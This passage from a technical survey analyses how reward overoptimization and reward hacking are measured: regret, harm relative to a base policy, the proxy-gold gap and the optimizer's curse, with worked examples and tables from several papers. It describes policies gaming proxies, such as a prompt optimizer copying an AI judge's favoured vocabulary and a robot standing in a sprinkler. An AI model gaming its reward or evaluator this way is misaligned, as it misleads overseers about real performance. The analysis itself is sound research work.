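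The theory is about regret, but the experiments report lift over the starting policy. The best policy here gets every question right, so regret would be the remaining error rate, which a reader can't work out without the starting accuracy. The choice of reward model matters much more than the choice of method. On MATH, replacing the Armo reward model with the smaller Llama one adds 20 points to best-of-n, while switching methods adds 5.

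*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a 1-billion-parameter language model and an AI judge as the gold evaluator. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n. Soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random but is more likely to pick those with high proxy scores, reduced the fall.

### What noise alone costs

Part of regret does not come from a policy exploiting its proxy. Suppose each answer's gold reward is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy score is the gold reward plus an independent error from the same distribution. The experimenter draws 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

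If the experimenter could select by gold reward, the selected answer would score 2.51 on average, which is the expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws. The proxy scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of √2, so the highest averages 3.55. On average, half of any proxy score is gold reward and half is error, because the two have equal variance. The answer selected by proxy therefore has an expected gold reward of 1.77, and regret against selection by gold is 0.73.

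| n | Selecting by gold | Selecting by proxy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.13 |

Gold reward rises at every step, so there is no drop from peak and no harm. Regret rises too, because selection by gold improves faster than selection by proxy. Someone who plotted only regret against n would see it rise steadily and might take that for overoptimization. Aminian and colleagues' definition would count it as overoptimization, because it includes every case where the reward model has any error, and that covers practically every run.

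None of the 0.73 regret is avoidable with only these 100 scores. Each answer's expected gold reward is half its proxy score, so the answer with the highest score also has the highest expected gold reward. Scoring each answer four times with independent errors and averaging the results would reduce the regret to 0.26. Drawing more answers also raises gold reward, but slowly. Selecting by proxy from about 3,000 answers gives the same gold reward as selecting by gold from 100.

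### How firmly α and β separate noise from failure

Gao and colleagues use this noise effect to interpret their fitted curves, in which α sets the early rise and β the later decline. Proxy reward grows roughly linearly with d, the square root of KL divergence. They suggest that the difference between the proxy's slope and α shows how much optimization goes into selecting noise. They attribute β mostly to failures outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, a reward model might learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

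If this were right, the α part would be loss from imperfect information, and the β part would be real degradation that a more robust proxy could prevent. It would also predict which of these losses fresh data can reduce. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers split a reinforcement learning run into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, gold reward increases by β × d × log k, while the α term doesn't change. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds.

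The argument for β works by elimination. When gold reward is normally distributed and the noise is independent and either normal or small, expected gold reward must keep rising with proxy reward. The measured curves fall, so something else must cause the fall. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the cause might be a different kind of noise, and such noise is easy to construct. Suppose the proxy is perfect except that a glitch adds 100 points to a random 1% of answers, regardless of quality. With best-of-n, expected gold reward climbs to 1.54 at about n = 25, while glitches are still rare in the sample. By n = 200 most samples contain at least one glitch, the winner is usually a glitched answer, and expected gold reward has fallen to 0.83. It falls even though the proxy is no worse on unusual answers than on typical ones.

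*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a more general version. If the noise is independent but sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with gold reward, selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually brings expected gold reward back to the average. In best-of-n it can't fall below the average, because a higher gold reward always raises an answer's proxy score, and so its chance of winning, whatever the noise distribution. Independent noise can therefore cause a drop from the peak, but it can't make a best-of-n policy end up below its starting point.

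The same paper tested two reward models to see whether heavy tails are realistic. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave ordinary chatbot text scores that looked approximately normal, which suggests that its errors are light-tailed too. Independent light-tailed errors wouldn't cause a decline, so the paper attributes Gao and colleagues' result to errors that depend on the answer's true quality. It leaves open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the ones it tested.

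Errors that depend on quality need not involve unfamiliar answers either. In an example from a footnote, gold reward is standard normal, and the proxy adds unbiased noise with a standard deviation of 2 to answers within one unit of the average and none to the others. Keep every answer with a proxy score above 1, and the average gold reward is 0.74. Raise the threshold to 3 and it falls to 0.34, because most answers with such high scores are mediocre ones with lucky errors. (The footnote says that the average goes to 0 at extreme thresholds. With the distributions as given, it goes to 1.)

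The reading of α is also problematic because the difference in slope depends on the scale of the proxy scores. In the 100-answer example, halving all the proxy scores makes each answer's score equal its expected gold reward, so the difference in slope disappears. But the same answer still scores highest, and regret is still 0.73. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies similarly after the experiments, to match the gold model's confidence. This would have removed at least some of the noise effect from the difference they interpret.

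For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d). Since log d is zero when d = 1, α is the fitted gold reward at a KL divergence of 1 nat, not a slope. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead would change α by an amount that depends on β, so α and β can't represent separate causes. Gao and colleagues also found that one value of α fits all their reinforcement learning runs, with proxies from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. This would be surprising if α reflected noise, since one would expect larger proxies to be less noisy.

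The distinction between noise and failure on unfamiliar answers is sensible, but the fitted coefficients don't establish it. A better test would be to label fresh comparisons from the optimized policy, retrain the proxy, and measure how much of the decline goes away.

### A limit set by data

The noise example takes the proxy's error as given, but in practice the error depends on how many comparisons developers collected. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve gold reward, but a single pass over 8,000 improved it substantially. They couldn't find a clean formula for how α and β change with the amount of data.

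Aouad and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and ask how much gold reward any method could gain. Their bound is

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The gain is measured from the starting policy, σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, and M is the number of comparisons. The probability that any given answer suits the prompt, p, represents how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another.

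The bound is the smaller of two limits. The KL limit comes from a standard inequality about how far an average can move when a probability distribution changes. For any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Minimizing this over t gives σ√(2K).

The data limit depends on how many answers the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are suitable. The data give no information about answers outside the comparisons, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Even with exact gold rewards for the suitable answers in the comparisons, the method could only pick the best of them, so the earlier bound on the highest of m normal draws, σ√(2 log m), applies. The extra 1 inside the logarithm covers the option of choosing an answer outside the comparisons.

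Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 90,000, the size of Gao and colleagues' training set. Then log(1 + 2pM) is about 7.5. With a KL budget of 2 nats, roughly that of best-of-19, the KL limit binds and the most anyone can gain is 2.0. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would not raise this limit. With a budget of 10 nats, roughly that of best-of-60,000, the data limit binds and the most anyone can gain is 3.9, instead of the 4.5 the KL budget alone would allow. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit only to 4.4.

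Once data is the limiting factor, the bound stays flat as K grows. Limited data doesn't force gold reward to fall, because a method could always ignore the extra budget. Any drop from the peak is therefore a failure of the particular method.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that, when the budgets are large, the best achievable gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound. But in their proof, the experimenter chooses which answers to compare and compares every pair within a small group. Their own experiment used separate pairs, so each answer appeared in just one comparison. In their mathematical setup, where answers have independent normal rewards, winning a single comparison raises an answer's expected reward by only 0.56σ, so with separate pairs no amount of data could push the gain above that.

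The experiment still found steady growth with more comparisons. The gold model labelled pairs of answers to up to 1,000 prompts, and Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. The proxies had never seen these answers, so their gains must come from recognizing features that good answers share. The theory treats every answer's reward as independent, so it has no such features, and only p stands in for them.

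A curve of the form a + b√(log M) fits peak gold reward well. For proxies trained on exact labels, it explains 99.2% of the variation with the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, 98.9% with 1.7 billion and 97.2% with 4 billion. When random noise flipped about a third of the labels, it explained 95.1% for the smallest proxy and 96.3% for the middle one. Growth in proportion to M or √M fits far worse, explaining 57% and 80% of the variation for the smallest proxy.

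Plain log M comes much closer to matching the fit of √(log M). For the smallest proxy, it explains 99.0% of the variation with exact labels and slightly more than √(log M) does with noisy ones, and statistical tests can't distinguish the two. The tests do favour √(log M) for the larger proxies with exact labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. After rescaling to match at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise, so fits to ten models each can do little to distinguish them.

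The fits support the claim that returns to data diminish very quickly, but because they also leave a and b free, they don't show that the measured peaks are near the bound. The normal distribution is another approximation. In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, gold rewards were skewed towards low values, with skewness between −0.22 and −0.75. If very good answers are rarer than they would be under a normal distribution, the true ceiling is probably lower than the formula gives.

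### Three ways to estimate the ceiling

To say how much of a run's regret was avoidable, an experimenter needs a number for the highest attainable score. Three such numbers can be calculated for the 100-answer example, where the proxy-selected policy scored 1.77. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats.

| Comparison | Gold reward | Regret against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting by gold from the same 100 answers | 2.51 | 0.73 |
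| Ideal policy trained on gold reward, same KL divergence | 2.69 | 0.92 |
| Theoretical bound, KL limit only | 2.69 | 0.92 |
| Best possible answer | no limit | infinite |

In the last row, regret against the best possible answer is infinite for every policy because a normal distribution has no maximum. Aminian and colleagues avoid this by assuming that rewards are bounded, and they define regret against both the best answer and the best policy under a KL penalty. Readers can learn little from a reported regret unless the paper names the comparison policy.

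Selecting by gold at the same n takes by far the least work of any option. In a best-of-n experiment, the gold model has already scored the whole pool of answers, so the experimenter only has to sort them by gold score instead of proxy score. The difference in gold score between the two selections is exactly the amount lost to the proxy's errors at that n. This method doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, which can produce answers that the starting policy would almost never give.

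For reinforcement learning, the natural comparison is a second policy trained in the same way but on gold reward. Any difference between the two policies then comes from the proxy or from luck in training. Karwowski and colleagues had a comparison of this kind in their small environments, but Gao and colleagues trained only against proxies. The obstacle is the compute needed for a large gold model to score every answer during training. The second policy also comes from a single run, and a better algorithm might beat it.

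Aouad and colleagues approximated an ideal KL-penalized policy without training one. They reweighted a fixed pool of answers, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. Using gold scores in the same formula would estimate the ideal gold-trained policy at any KL divergence the pool can support, which is up to 9 nats for 8,192 answers.

Both of these comparisons assume perfect knowledge of gold reward, which no method could get from a limited number of preference comparisons. They therefore tend to overstate how well a policy could do, and some of the regret counted as avoidable is actually unavoidable. In the example, all of the regret is unavoidable, because no rule could have done better with the same proxy scores.

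The theoretical bound is the only one of the three that accounts for the amount of data, but it depends on p, which nobody has measured. With 90,000 comparisons and a budget of 10 nats, changing p from 0.001 to 1 raises the limit from 3.2σ to 4.5σ. The bound is more useful for judging whether data or KL divergence is the bottleneck than for estimating avoidable regret.

An experimenter can also estimate the ceiling from below, because it must be at least as high as the best result any method has achieved with the same proxy and starting policy. In Huang and colleagues' GSM8K results with the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% and the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, so at least 6.5 points of the regret of best-of-n were avoidable. With the Llama reward model, the two methods finished within 0.1 points of each other, so the comparison gives no evidence of avoidable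 regret. The true ceiling lies between the best result so far and the result of selecting by gold, so these two results give a good estimate of it when they are close together.

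## When training leaves the model worse than it started

Harm is above zero only when developers would have been better off skipping the training. An experimenter needs only two gold scores to calculate it, one for the starting policy and one for the final policy. It is harder to decide which policy the final one should have to outscore.

### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if some policy has a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. The definition does not involve a starting policy.

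Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the pair is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2), so the pair is hackable.

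This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but once policies can involve chance, even the proxy that covers two rooms becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a higher true reward, 1, but a proxy reward of 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant. In the earlier walker example, the proxy points east and the true reward points 60 degrees north of east, so a step south-east gains proxy reward and loses true reward. Any two rewards that point in different directions allow a step like this, and a policy that gives every action some probability can be adjusted to take it. Restricting the set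 to policies with nearly the highest possible proxy reward doesn't help, because such steps are possible within that set too. Useful unhackable pairs are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite.

Nearly every proxy is therefore hackable, so the label is a poor guide to what happens in a given run. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change along the way. They suggest that later definitions could ignore small reversals in true reward, or weight each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it. Marklund and colleagues add that you can't tell from a proxy's hackability whether the trained policy is beneficial or detrimental. The invented runs A, B and C could all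 have used the same hackable proxy, but only B ended worse than it started.

### Ending below the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a chosen base policy instead of comparing any pair of policies. They require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has lower true reward than the base policy. If the base policy is also the starting policy, hacking in this sense is the same as harm above zero.

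The correlation requirement excludes proxies that were never reasonable. A policy trained on the true reward with its sign flipped would do terribly, but nobody would call that reward hacking. The requirement still allows a proxy to be wildly wrong in states the base policy never visits. In traffic, for instance, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. But a policy that controls some of the cars can raise average speed by parking one on a motorway on-ramp. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely, while the cars behind the parked one wait forever.

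In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw explains that the base policy is a suitable threshold between mediocre results and hacking because it represents the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the proxy, or the behaviour that supplied the data for learning it. The paper gives a more practical and more convincing reason, which is that the designer may be better off just using the base policy if training produces a worse one.

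### Five experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments, and built a base policy for each:

- **Traffic:** the true reward favours short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
- **Pandemic:** the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost. The base policy imitates a mixture of real government strategies and hand-written ones.
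- **Glucose:** the policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first. The base policy imitates a standard automatic controller.
- **Language model:** the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters and the gold model has 8 billion. The base policy is a fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion.
- **Gridworld:** a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered. The base policy was trained on the true reward and then made to act at random 10% of the time.

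The experiments included policies trained on each proxy without any penalty, and with several penalties for moving away from the base policy. The usual KL penalty compares the actions the two policies choose in each state. The paper's own penalty compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. The difference matters when small changes add up. In the glucose environment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range.

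The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
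| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

(For a chatbot that gives single answers, penalizing actions and penalizing states and actions amount to the same thing. The language-model figure in the fifth column comes from a penalty that differs from the KL one only in its formula.)

Without a penalty, all five policies ended far below their bases, so all are clear cases of harm. With the penalty on states and actions, none did. However, a policy can avoid harm and still miss most of the possible improvement. In the pandemic environment, the penalized policy improved on its base by 1.09 without doing harm, but this was only 11% of the 9.61 improvement achieved by training on the true reward. In the glucose environment, the same penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward.

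Two entries in the last column call for caution. In the gridworld, a penalized policy beat the one trained on the true reward, so training on the true reward does not set the upper limit that Laidlaw and colleagues intended. They left out the language-model run because a policy could hack the gold model too, given enough optimization, so the gain from 16.37 to 16.94 is only a gain in the gold model's score.

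The penalized results also somewhat overstate how well a penalty would work in practice. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that earlier researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty, which a developer can't do when the true reward is unknown. A badly chosen penalty could leave a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

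### A guarantee against harm

The penalty on states and actions comes from a theorem about harm. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure all gains over the base policy in standard deviations of the rewards it receives. For any policy that goes only where the base policy sometimes goes, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ) / r

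The χ² divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. It is calculated by dividing how often the policy does something by how often the base policy does it, averaging this ratio over the policy's own behaviour, and subtracting 1. A policy that keeps to half of the base policy's behaviour, in the same proportions, does everything in that half twice as often, so χ² is 1. If it keeps to a fifth, the ratio is 5 and χ² is 4.

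Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5, so training can't have done harm. If the policy moved further to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² = 4, the lower bound falls to (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, and harm is possible.

Liu and colleagues calculated the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation, which is 0.8 in the first example and −0.24 in the second. They then trained policies to maximize this worst case directly. The base policy always scores 0, so a positive score guarantees no harm if the assumed correlation is right. Their policies had better worst-case scores than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. However, some policies visited states that the base policy never visits, where the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be. Liu and colleagues left those trajectories out of the evaluation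 and reported their frequency separately, so a positive score doesn't rule out harm from the most dangerous behaviour.

A guarantee that training does no harm keeps regret low only if the base policy is already good. The trained policy's regret equals the base policy's regret minus the gain over the base policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues state a corollary of this form. In the pandemic environment, the base policy's regret was at least 9.61, so a guarantee of no harm would still have allowed regret of that size.

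### What would have happened without the agent

Marklund and colleagues argue that regret cannot distinguish a suboptimal outcome from a detrimental one. Suppose the best policy would achieve a value of 10 and an AI agent achieves 7. Regret is then 3, regardless of what people would have achieved without the agent. The agent has helped them if they would have achieved 5, but left them worse off by 1 if they would have achieved 8.

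One proposal is to measure performance against baseline value, the expected value if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on with whatever they were doing. Anything below baseline value is detrimental.

Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, orthogonal value, because a single threshold would also count a robot knocking over a vase as a catastrophe. Orthogonal value is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, this course of events is a random sequence of states that is independent of the true reward and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one the shortest computer program can describe.

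Much of the world suits people because they have spent a long time making it so, and a world generated without regard to their preferences would lack those improvements. In the computer game Minecraft, a very short program can fill a billion cells with random blocks, but the result will almost certainly contain no city. It will almost certainly not contain the city the designer would hate most either, so orthogonal value is far better than the worst case.

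For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

With η = 0, this includes anything at or below the baseline, while with η = 1 it includes only cases where the agent has undone everything that makes the baseline better than a world where human wishes have no influence.

The worked example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares whose edges wrap around. One randomly placed square is desirable and another is undesirable. Reward is close to 1 near the desirable square, close to −1 near the undesirable one, and fades to 0 further away. The state starts fairly near the desirable square, because people have already been improving things. Without the agent, the state moves one square closer at each time step with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put. Each time step's reward counts for 10% less than that of the one before.

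Baseline value is about 7.8, made up of 4.1 for staying at the starting square forever and 3.7 for the progress people would go on to make. Orthogonal value is exactly 0, because a square chosen without knowing where the two special squares are is equally likely to be near either, and the positive and negative rewards cancel on average. An agent's performance is therefore 0.1-catastrophic at about 7.0 or below, 0.5-catastrophic at 3.9 or below, and 1-catastrophic at 0 or below.

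An agent that froze the state at its starting square would earn 4.1. It would destroy nothing, and a comparison with the world on the day of deployment would show no loss. Yet it would fall 47% of the way from baseline value to orthogonal value, because it would prevent all the progress people were about to make. The word "catastrophic" is debatable here. Marklund and colleagues concede that nothing in the grid feels like a catastrophe, and they justify the word with an informal argument about Minecraft.

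### Two objections to the base policy

One of Marklund and colleagues' two objections to the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues is that the base policy is a free choice. If the base is very good, a policy that ends below it may still be useful. The gridworld experiment supports this objection. Laidlaw and colleagues added random actions to its base policy to leave room for improvement. The policy with the KL penalty scored 6.33, above that base (5.86) but below the policy trained on the true reward (8.54). If the policy trained on the true reward were the base, the same result would count as hacking.

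The choice of base policy is somewhat constrained, because the proxy must also correlate with the true reward under that policy. For a developer who already has a working model, the choice is obvious. Baseline value also involves choices, since someone has to model what people would do without the agent, which is easy on a grid but very hard for a product with a billion users.

The other objection is that one baseline gives no scale, so a policy slightly below the base is classified the same way as one far below it. In the pandemic results, one penalized policy, which is not in the table above, scored −12.29. This is 0.03 below the base policy, less than the standard deviation of 0.05 across training runs. Under a literal reading of the definition, this policy hacked its reward, just like the unpenalized one that fell by 17.31.

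This objection is correct about the yes-or-no definition, but reporting the size of the harm answers most of it. The theorem already provides a usable unit by expressing changes in standard deviations of the base policy's true reward. A second reference point would help show how bad a fall of two standard deviations is. In a language-model experiment, the closest thing to orthogonal value is probably the gold reward of random text. This would be easy to measure, though reward models can be erratic on text so unlike their training data.

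### The same model against five baselines

Runs A and B from the earlier example finished with gold rewards of 0.4 and −0.3. The table compares them with five baselines, whose values are also invented.

| Baseline | Gold reward | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | −6.0 | +6.4 | +5.7 |
| Pretrained model | −1.5 | +1.9 | +1.2 |
| Fine-tuned model (starting policy) | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
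| No deployment, people write their own answers | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| System now in use | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.9 |

Run B is better than the pretrained model but worse than the fine-tuned one. Run A beats everything except the system it would replace. For research on reward hacking, the fine-tuned model is the right baseline, because comparing against it isolates the effect of the latest round of training. A company deciding whether to release the model should compare it with the system now in use. In coding tasks, researchers can also compare a model with one trained without the loophole.

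A random policy is usually too low a standard, and what it means to beat one depends on the environment. Marklund and colleagues note that an agent pressing random keys in Minecraft would hardly affect the world, so the agent's value would be only slightly below the baseline. In a more fragile environment, random actions could be disastrous, and doing better than them would mean very little.

The natural baseline for judging a model's effect on society is what would happen if it weren't deployed, but a gold model can't measure that baseline properly. It can score the answers people would have written themselves, but not the time they would have spent writing them.

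### Harm that averages hide

Harm compares two averages, so it can be zero even when the model has become much worse for some users. Suppose a model learns to give longer answers. On 80 of 100 prompts, gold reward rises by 0.5. On the other 20, which call for a short reply, it falls by 1.0. The average change is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.0 = +0.2, so there is no harm by the usual measure.

An alternative is to calculate harm for each prompt and then average, counting every improvement as zero, which gives 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2. The two figures together describe the run much better than either alone. Gains on some prompts raised the average by 0.4 and losses on others lowered it by 0.2, for a net gain of 0.2.

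Noise inflates harm per prompt, much as it inflates the drop from peak. Suppose the experimenter scores 16 answers per prompt from each model, and gold scores vary between answers with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of about 0.35. Even if training had changed nothing, half the prompts would appear to have got worse, and average harm per prompt would be about 0.14. Splitting the answers into two halves, as in held-out peak selection, removes this bias.

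Summaries across training runs can hide harm too. In the traffic environment, Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a KL penalty on the states that the policy visits. The median true reward across five runs was −1.34 thousand, above the base policy's −2.28 thousand, but the standard deviation was 22.6 thousand. These figures fit four runs that ended near −1.3 thousand and a fifth that ended between −50 and −60 thousand, about as low as the policies trained with no penalty. The median doesn't show that a developer who used this method would have roughly a one-in-five chance of disaster.

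### Separate guarantees for regret and harm

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proves separate results about regret and harm. Its method trains a policy on a human-written proxy reward, asks people to compare the policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the proxy. It then repeats the process with the corrected reward. When the proxy ranks two trajectories differently from a person, the method is designed to favour lowering the reward of the worse one, on the theory that most bad proxies give bad behaviour too much reward.

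Total regret over T rounds of comparisons grows no faster than about √T, so a hundred times as many rounds would cut the bound on average regret per round to about a tenth. The proof assumes that the true return is a linear function of known features. It also requires a version of the method that sometimes compares the pair of policies it is most uncertain about instead of the usual two. Under this bound, the policy can still be worse than the reference policy in any particular round, especially an early one.

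The guarantee about harm applies to a simpler version, which always compares the trained policy with the reference policy. Once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, its true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. This is because the trained policy is optimal for the corrected reward, which is consistent with every comparison people have made between the two policies. If the reference policy had behaved better in any of those comparisons, the corrected reward would reflect that, and the trained policy would no longer be optimal. This argument requires people to compare every possible pair of trajectories without error, and to judge each trajectory by how far it falls short of optimal behaviour. The guarantee ensures only that the trained policy's regret is no higher than the reference policy's.

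Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the simpler version in their main experiments, so the regret bound doesn't apply there. The harm guarantee doesn't strictly apply either, because the simulated labels were noisy and based on total reward. The method still produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four environments (traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato).

They report these results on a scale where the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1. A score below 0 is harm, and the distance to 1 is roughly the avoidable part of regret. But their main plots show every score below −1 as −1. On the same scale, the unpenalized policies of Laidlaw and colleagues would score about −1.3 in the gridworld, −1.8 in the pandemic, −18 for glucose and −41 in traffic, so all four would appear as −1. The traffic score is so low partly because the base policy already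 did nearly as well as the one trained on the true reward, which makes each unit on the scale small.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also replaced the reference policy with a randomly initialized one, and the method performed about as well as before. A poor reference policy is good enough for learning the correction because it only has to provide a useful contrast. But it is nearly useless as a standard for harm, since the guarantee is then only that the final policy will be no worse than an untrained one.

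## The gap between proxy and true reward

The proxy-gold gap measures how much the proxy overstates a policy's gold reward, so it differs from both regret and harm. In the opening example, run C had the largest gap, 1.7, although its gold reward never fell. Its regret was also 1.7, but only because its final proxy reward happened to equal the best policy's gold reward. If the proxy reward had been 1.0 instead of 2.0 for the same policy, the gap would have been 0.7 and the regret still 1.7.

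Wahi describes a real case much like run C. An optimizer rewrote the prompt of a system that identifies defects. One rewrite adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

Gao and colleagues treated the gap as a sign of exploitation. They optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy gained less gold reward, but the gaps were almost the same, which suggested that larger policies don't exploit the proxy more. Two of their other results show that a larger gap need not mean a worse policy. Adding a KL penalty widened the gap at a given KL divergence without measurably changing gold reward, and reinforcement learning began with a larger gap than best-of-n but reached a higher peak gold reward.

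### Putting both scores on one scale

Subtracting one score from another makes sense only if they share a zero point and a unit. Gao and colleagues recentred every reward model's scores on the starting policy, which gives them a common zero point, so the gap is zero before optimization begins.

The unit is set by the formula that converts a difference in reward between two answers into the probability that the first is better, 1/(1 + e^−difference). A difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on labels that recorded only which answer had the higher gold reward, not the gold model's probabilities. To correct for this, they multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that brought its probabilities closest to the gold model's on held-out comparisons. If a proxy typically gave a difference of 3 where the gold model gave 1, the constant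 would be about a third. Anyone who then rescales the gold scores has to rescale the proxy scores by the same factor.

Rescaling a finished run's proxy scores changes the gap but not the model. The table does this for the three invented runs.

| Proxy scores multiplied by | Gap, run A | Gap, run B | Gap, run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
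| 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

Regret, drop and harm are the same in every row, but run C has the largest gap at the original scale and run B has the largest at half that scale. The ranking of runs by gap depends only on proxy reward when the proxy's multiplier is very large, and only on gold reward when it is near zero.

Rescaling the reward before the run wouldn't affect best-of-n either, but it can affect reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, since halving the reward doubles the penalty's relative weight.

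A badly chosen scale can distort the measured gap between proxy and true reward. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained language models on preference data with three strengths of a constraint that keeps a model close to its reference. They then optimized each model against learned reward models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics. To calculate the gap, they divided each reward by its own starting value, then subtracted the true reward from the proxy. In one run, the gap reached −3 million. The most likely cause is a starting accuracy of zero. The formula adds only about 0.00000012 to the denominator, so a later accuracy of 36% would become 3 million.

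The gap is the proxy minus the true reward, so the mostly negative values mean that the proxy underestimates true performance. Sahoo and colleagues interpret them as overestimation. Their measure of damage, which adds up only the positive gaps, rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the constraint got stronger, and they conclude that more cautious training leads to more hacking. They don't report accuracy separately, so a reader can't tell whether any of the three models got worse at mathematics.

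### The optimizer's curse

Optimization tends to produce a positive gap even when the proxy is unbiased and on the right scale. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that even if every estimate is unbiased, someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high.

In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is 0.85. With ten options, it is 1.54. Regret is zero in both cases because all the options are equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the example but calls the disappointment "regret", although it involves no comparison with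 a better option.

The proof is short. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, and let i be the chosen option and j the truly best one. Then

V(i) − μ(i) ≥ V(i) − μ(j) ≥ V(j) − μ(j)

The first inequality holds because j has the highest true value, and the second because i has the highest estimate. The estimate of j is unbiased, so the last expression averages zero, and the disappointment on the left must therefore average at least zero.

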